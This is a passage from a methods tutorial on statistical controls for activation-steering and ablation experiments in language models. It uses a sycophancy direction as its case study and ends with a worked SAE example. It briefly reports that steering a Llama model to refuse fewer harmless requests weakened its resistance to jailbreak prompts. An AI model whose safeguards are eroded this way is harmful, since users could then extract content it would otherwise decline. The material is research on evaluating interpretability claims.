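The 960 control directions received the same KL dose. A third were isotropic, a third came from the span of the activations' top eight principal components, and a third were sign-randomised. Sign-randomised directions are also called label-shuffled, because swapping the labels within a pair flips the sign of its difference.

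| Control family | Effect reached by the top 5% of draws | Draws that matched the real direction | Adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.01558 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

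At a threshold of 0.01, the direction passed against the first two families and failed against the third. The p-values are rank p-values with a Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any adjusted value that is smaller than the one before it to match. The first two families each gave 1/321, or 0.0031, which the correction raised to 0.00935. The third gave 5/321, or 0.01558, which did not change.

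The direction failed narrowly, since four of the 320 draws matched and it would have passed with two. If the true match rate is 4 in 320, a new set of 320 draws would contain two or fewer matches about 24% of the time.

The direction clearly failed a second test, which was based on the questions where steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 changes was −1.5, so steering moved the model the wrong way by 1.5 or more on at least seven questions. The adjusted p-values were 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794. This test measures reliability more than specificity, since making no edit would give a change of zero and score better than the real direction. A direction with a large average effect can easily fail the test if its effect varies between questions.

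### Why sign-randomised controls resemble the tested direction

The four sign-randomised draws that outperformed the real direction had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. They were so similar to it that their success is only weak evidence against a role for the concept. Luo and colleagues call this overlap alignment leakage and derived a simple formula for its size.

Let d₁, …, dₙ be the differences between the paired activations, and let u be the unit vector along their average. Each difference has a component pᵢ = dᵢ·u along that average. A sign-randomised control is

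r = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

Its component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ. The signs are independent and average zero, so the variances add up and this component has a standard deviation of rms(p)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. By the same argument, the typical length of r is rms(|d|)/√n. Dividing the first by the second cancels √n:

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(p) / rms(|d|)

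Suppose every difference has length 5 and a component of 3 along the average, so A is 0.6. With 100 pairs, the control typically has a component of 0.3 along the average and a length of 0.5. With 10,000 pairs, these fall to 0.03 and 0.05. The ratio is 0.6 in both cases, so collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the leakage.

For the sycophancy direction, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. Luo and colleagues also simulated sign-randomised controls for 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. A had a correlation of 0.979 with the simulated spread and an average error of 0.075, and the spread was at least 0.44 in every case. All 21 combinations came from two related series of Qwen models and three sets of pairs, so other models may show less leakage.

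In the extreme case, this can make a genuine match fail. If the concept changed the activations in exactly the same way in every pair, all the differences would be identical and A would be 1. Every control would then point in the real direction or its exact opposite. Once rescaled to the same dose, about half the controls would tie with the real direction, so the p-value would be near 0.5 however strong the effect was.

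In the example with 100 pairs, the real average has a length of 3, while a typical sign-randomised average has a length of only 0.5 because random signs make the differences cancel. That gap is good evidence that the labels matter, but rescaling the averages to match the dose removes it. Researchers could test the unscaled lengths separately, without any steering.

Luo and colleagues also compared each control's effect with its cosine to the real direction:

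| Average cosine with the real direction | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real direction) | 4.23 | 100% |

The sign of the direction clearly matters, since adding its opposite moved the score by −3.90. But directions with a cosine of only 0.3 to the tested direction produced most of the effect, so the result supports a claim about a broad region around it, not about that direction in particular. The table pools three families that differ in more than their cosines, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

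None of the three families rules out the possibility that the direction partly represents saying "No" or opposing the user. In the pairs used to build it, the resisting answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". Luo and colleagues tested this explanation on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which fits opposition to the user better than respect for facts.

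### Rules for combining controls

A researcher who runs several controls needs a rule for drawing an overall conclusion. The strictest common choice is an intersection–union test, which rejects the overall null hypothesis only if every component test rejects its own (*Familial inference*, 2022). The match therefore has to beat every control, so the largest p-value determines the result. Luo and colleagues applied this rule to the average and worst-case tests together, and the sycophancy direction failed.

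An intersection–union test needs no correction for the number of controls. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) explains that one lucky result can't produce an overall pass when every test must pass. Luo and colleagues' Holm correction was therefore stricter than their overall rule required. Without it, their initial 100 draws per family would have been enough, since 1/101 is just under 0.01. The correction is still useful for claims about individual families, such as "the direction beats isotropic controls".

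A partial conjunction test requires the match to beat at least k of m controls. Liang, Zhang and Janson (2022), in *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning*, define its null hypothesis as fewer than k real effects among the m tests. One standard version discards the k − 1 smallest p-values and applies a Bonferroni correction to the rest:

p = (m − k + 1) × the k-th smallest p-value

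For the average effect in SteerCheck, requiring the match to pass at least two of the three controls gives a p-value of 2 × 0.0031 = 0.006, which passes at 0.01, but requiring all three gives 0.016, which fails. The Bonferroni version is suitable here because it is valid under any dependence between the p-values, and these are dependent because every comparison uses the same measured effect of the match. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, lists Fisher's and Stouffer's methods among those that assume independence.

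Stricter rules have less power. Suppose that each of three tests, run alone at a 5% threshold, would detect a real effect 80% of the time. If the tests were independent and their scores followed a normal curve, the rules would compare as follows:

| Rule | Requirement at the 5% level | Chance of passing when the match truly beats all three controls |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | One p-value of at most 0.017 | 95% |
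| At least two of three | Two p-values of at most 0.025 | 78% |
| All three | All p-values of at most 0.05 | 51% |

In practice the tests tend to pass or fail together, so the chance of passing all three is between 51% and 80%. Requiring all three to pass is also conservative when there is no real effect, since three independent tests would then all pass about once in 8,000 attempts.

Partial conjunction is a poor fit for controls of different kinds. A match that passes two of three controls could have beaten an isotropic direction and an orthogonal one, which are nearly the same control, and failed against nearby features. Partial conjunction works better when the tests are interchangeable. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses it to test whether one algorithm outperforms another on at least u of N datasets, and a researcher could do the same with training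 seeds, models or well-separated layers.

Under a strict maximum rule, a match has to score above the hardest control. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, compared each observed score with the highest 95th percentile of any control family. When all the families use the same score, this is equivalent to the intersection–union test at a 5% threshold, because a score above the highest percentile is above all of them. Kendiukhov used an automated system to test 141 hypotheses about models of gene activity. About 27 passed their main control, and fewer than 15 passed the strict rule. SteerCheck's average effect of 4.23 would also have passed this version of the rule, since the highest percentile was 4.12.

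The rule is stricter when the match must beat the best control score instead of a percentile. Jia (2026) used this comparison in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* when predicting brain recordings from language-model features, and 67 of 432 configurations passed. The best of several noisy controls scores high partly by luck. If the real features were as good as nine controls, they would come first only a tenth of the time, or in about 43 of 432 configurations, and would on average score well below the best control. Jia's real features scored below the best control on average in all three datasets, so this is weak evidence that they were worse than typical controls.

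### Passing one control and failing another

In SteerCheck, the match beat the isotropic directions but not the sign-randomised ones. The two p-values don't establish that sign-randomised directions have stronger effects, since p-values on opposite sides of a threshold may be almost the same. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* gives the example of 0.009 and 0.011 with a threshold of 0.01. Much larger gaps can also be noise. According to *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a blog post on statistics, two runs of the same experiment could easily give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, because the underlying estimates would be only 1.1 standard errors apart.

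A direct comparison of two controls doesn't involve the match at all, because its effect cancels:

(match − control A) − (match − control B) = control B − control A

In SteerCheck, four sign-randomised draws and no isotropic draws matched the real direction. If the two families were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so these counts alone don't show a difference. The full distributions do show one, since the strongest of the 320 isotropic draws had an effect of 2.78, while the top 5% of sign-randomised draws (16 directions) had effects of at least 4.12.

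Researchers can't assume that one type of control is always the strictest, because the order can change between models. On new data, Luo and colleagues compared the 95th percentiles of the sign-randomised and isotropic effects. The sign-randomised percentile was higher by 0.39 in Qwen (with a 99% lower bound of 0.26), but lower by 0.01 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and by 0.60 in Gemma-3-27B. Sign-randomised controls were therefore clearly harder to beat only in Qwen.

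A match can also pass a comparison with an active control but fail one with the unedited model. When *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered stories at strength 8, both adding and subtracting the tested direction differed significantly from the random control, but only subtracting it differed significantly from no steering. At strength 16, the random direction lowered the score, so comparing with it made the tested direction's increase look larger and its decrease look smaller. A report should therefore include both comparisons.

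### When a failure is informative

*Interaction effect* emphasises that a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. A researcher can treat a failure as evidence against a match only if a positive control shows that the test could have detected one.

Luo and colleagues built positive controls by mixing the gradient of the behaviour score with a perpendicular vector, which gave directions with a known cosine to the gradient. They counted a cosine as detectable if at least three of four such directions exceeded the 95th percentile of all three control families. Directions with a cosine of 0.20 met this criterion, with an average effect of 4.27, but those with a cosine of 0.15 did not, with an average effect of 3.94. The sycophancy direction had a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient, so the full test could easily miss a direction of about that strength. Against isotropic controls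 alone, a cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough for detection, even under the stricter 1% threshold. Because the experiment's sensitivity depended on the control family, a positive control has to be tested against each family separately.

In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues ran the complete test on a direction that makes a model continue English text in French. The direction passed in both Qwen and DeepSeek, even on the worst-case test, which shows that a strong effect can satisfy every requirement. A direction for reducing toxicity passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

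These passes are weaker evidence about the original failure than they seem. The experiment used 512 test questions instead of 128, and its sign-randomised controls had exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in each block of 16 pairs. This balance cancels whatever all the pairs have in common, so these controls probably overlapped less with the tested direction and were easier to beat.

The passes were also sensitive to a small bias in the signs. Sign randomisation assumes that, without the concept, either orientation of a pair is equally likely. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes Rosenbaum's sensitivity model, which relaxes this assumption by letting the probability lie anywhere between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). At Γ = 1.10, which allows probabilities from 0.476 to 0.524, none of the three passes remained secure.

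Small biases add up over many pairs. With 128 pairs, a probability of 0.524 shifts the average sign by 0.048, about half of its standard deviation. That could overturn a narrow result, but surprisingly, Qwen's French direction, whose margin over its controls was by far the largest, also stopped passing. Luo and colleagues describe the bound as conservative, so the lost pass is better read as a warning about the assumption than as evidence that the French effect isn't specific.

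When a test has limited sensitivity, the report should give the smallest effect the test could have detected. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) ablated directions associated with empathy and found no difference from random ablation in two cases with only 15 examples. That sample was too small to detect effects below about one point, and the paper claims only that there was no large effect. Failures are more informative in the two Pythia-160M settings of *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, where the ablation test detected 90% of the gradient directions. The SAE features that failed the test there probably had weaker effects on their tokens than those directions did.

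### From a pattern of results to a claim

The controls that a match beats determine how specific the claim can be:

| Pattern of results | Permitted claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fails against shuffled pairs or an untrained model | The score doesn't support the match | Use a score that responds to the pairing |
| Differs from no edit, fails against random directions | An edit of this size changes the outcome | Check the dose and whether the output is coherent |
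| Beats random directions, fails against nearby features | The direction of the edit matters in that layer, but nothing singles out this feature | Compare the controls' effects with their cosines |
| Beats random directions, fails against shuffled labels | Orientation matters; the role of the concept is unresolved | Calculate A and the controls' cosines |
| Beats nearby features, fails against random directions | No claim of specificity yet | Check whether the random edits broke the model |
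| Beats every control on average, fails on the worst cases | The average effect is specific, but the edit is unreliable | Describe the inputs on which it fails |
| Beats every control at one site only | The match has support at that site, after correction for the search | Repeat the test at that site on new data |
| Fails every control, and the positive control passes | An effect as large as the positive control's is unlikely | Report the largest effect the data allow |
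| Fails every control, and the positive control also fails | No conclusion about the match | Repair the test |
| Beats every control at every planned site | The effect is specific relative to those controls | For two features, test whether they are interchangeable |

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a match that had a larger effect than a random direction but a smaller one than structured directions. The study steered models with function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a particular task, and compared each with directions of equal length. In Qwen, the target vector had a standardised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction and 0.612 to 0.665 for three structured directions. This supports only the claim that structured directions can change the answer in Qwen, and even that is somewhat uncertain because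 there was only one random draw. In Llama, the target scored 0.824 and the four comparison directions scored between −0.316 and 0.085, so the target's effect was specific relative to those four.

When a control reproduces a result, the properties that the control preserved are enough to explain it. Kendiukhov found more loop-like structure in a gene model's representations than in shuffled data, in at least 11 of 12 layers for each tissue. There was no significant difference in 24 tests when the control kept each gene's number of neighbours but changed which genes they were. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours, but this failed control suggests the opposite, because networks with different neighbours had about as much of this structure.

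In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) wrote down beforehand what a pass against each control would establish. The study simulated the wiring of a fruit-fly larva's brain and looked for circuits with an unusually large role in its dynamics. The lateral horn, a centre for smell, seemed to be one, but 36% of random sets of the same number of neurons were also extreme, so Therianos withdrew the claim. The mushroom body, a centre for learning, passed the same check, with 4.7% of random sets extreme.

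The claim should also name the outcome, because "specific" has a second meaning in work on steering. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use it for edits that leave other behaviour unchanged. They steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one common method lowered a safety score from 0.97 to 0.93 on harmful requests, but from 0.55 to 0.27 on requests with a jailbreak (text designed to get round the model's safeguards). A direction could beat every substitute direction and still have this side effect.

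Different measures of the same behaviour can also disagree. In human ratings of text from Luo and colleagues' steered models, steering raised the share of factually correct responses to mistaken users by 17.2 percentage points in DeepSeek and by only 1.6 in Qwen. Yet Qwen was the only model that had passed the test with right and wrong users on any automatic score. Eftekharizadeh recommends fixing the order in which to read such measures and never using a success on one to excuse a failure on another. He also warns that when a model always picks its most likely next token, a small edit can leave the text unchanged, so zero effect on the text doesn't mean the edit did nothing inside the model.

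### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher claims that an SAE feature represents the capital cities of countries at layers 11 to 13. The researcher ablates it at each layer and measures the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about capitals. Before the test, the researcher draws 199 random directions for each layer and 199 other features with similar firing rates and activation sizes from that layer's SAE. Every edit subtracts a vector of the same length at the same tokens. The positive control is a direction trained on separate questions to remove knowledge of capitals.

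| Layer | Drop in accuracy (95% interval) | Random draws with at least as large a drop | Nearby features with at least as large a drop | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.2) | 58 (p = 0.295) | 90 (p = 0.455) | No detectable drop |
| 12 | 6.2 (4.8 to 7.6) | 0 (p = 0.005) | 31 (p = 0.16) | Larger than every control |
| 13 | 1.9 (0.5 to 3.3) | 11 (p = 0.06) | 74 (p = 0.375) | Larger than every control |

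At layer 12, the p-value for random directions is 1/200 = 0.005, or 0.015 after a Bonferroni correction for three layers. The p-value for nearby features is 32/200 = 0.16. With 199 draws, its standard error is about 0.03, so more draws would make it more precise but probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

Layer 11 supports no conclusion, because the positive control failed there too. At layer 13 the test works and ablation does lower accuracy, but many nearby features lower it as much. The claim about the whole span therefore fails, and the report could read:

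> Ablating the feature at layer 12 lowered accuracy on capitals by 6.2 points, more than ablating any of 199 random directions did (p = 0.015, corrected for three layers). Of 199 features with similar activity, 31 lowered it at least as much when ablated (p = 0.16). The direction of the edit matters at this layer, but the effect is not specific to this feature. Layer 13 showed no specific effect, and the test at layer 11 could not have detected one.

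The cosines of the 31 features would help explain the result. If most were above 0.5, the features might be parts of the same concept that the SAE split up. If most were near zero, ablating many active features at layer 12 probably damages recall. Running the same ablations on unrelated questions would then show how general the damage is.

### What to report

A report should separate analytic choices made before seeing the results from those made afterwards, because such choices can change the conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran thousands of defensible analyses of one model's behaviour on one task and compared their conclusions about which part of the model was responsible. Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common conclusion was that early layers were responsible, and the next most common was that late layers were.

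*Criterion I3 — Specificity* sets a short minimum for reporting: name the control, give its score beside the score for the tested edit, give the ratio of the two, and say so if there was no control. The ratio is the least useful item, because it becomes unstable when the control's effect is near zero and has no clear meaning when that effect is negative. A difference with an interval avoids both problems. A fuller report of a feature match would include:

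- every site and control tested, including those that failed or that the researcher added later
- how the researcher built each control, what it preserved and removed, and how its dose compared with that of the tested edit
- the number of independent control directions, kept separate from the number of prompts or runs
- the effect of the match and the distribution of control effects at each site, with intervals and exact p-values
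- the cosines between the controls and the match, how often they were active on the same tokens, and A for sign-randomised controls
- the result of a positive control against each family, or the smallest effect the test could detect
- exclusions and their reasons, such as the 5.3% of attempted controls for which *How Far Can You Steer?* couldn't match the KL dose
- which sites, outcomes, thresholds and combining rules the researcher fixed in advance, and which came later
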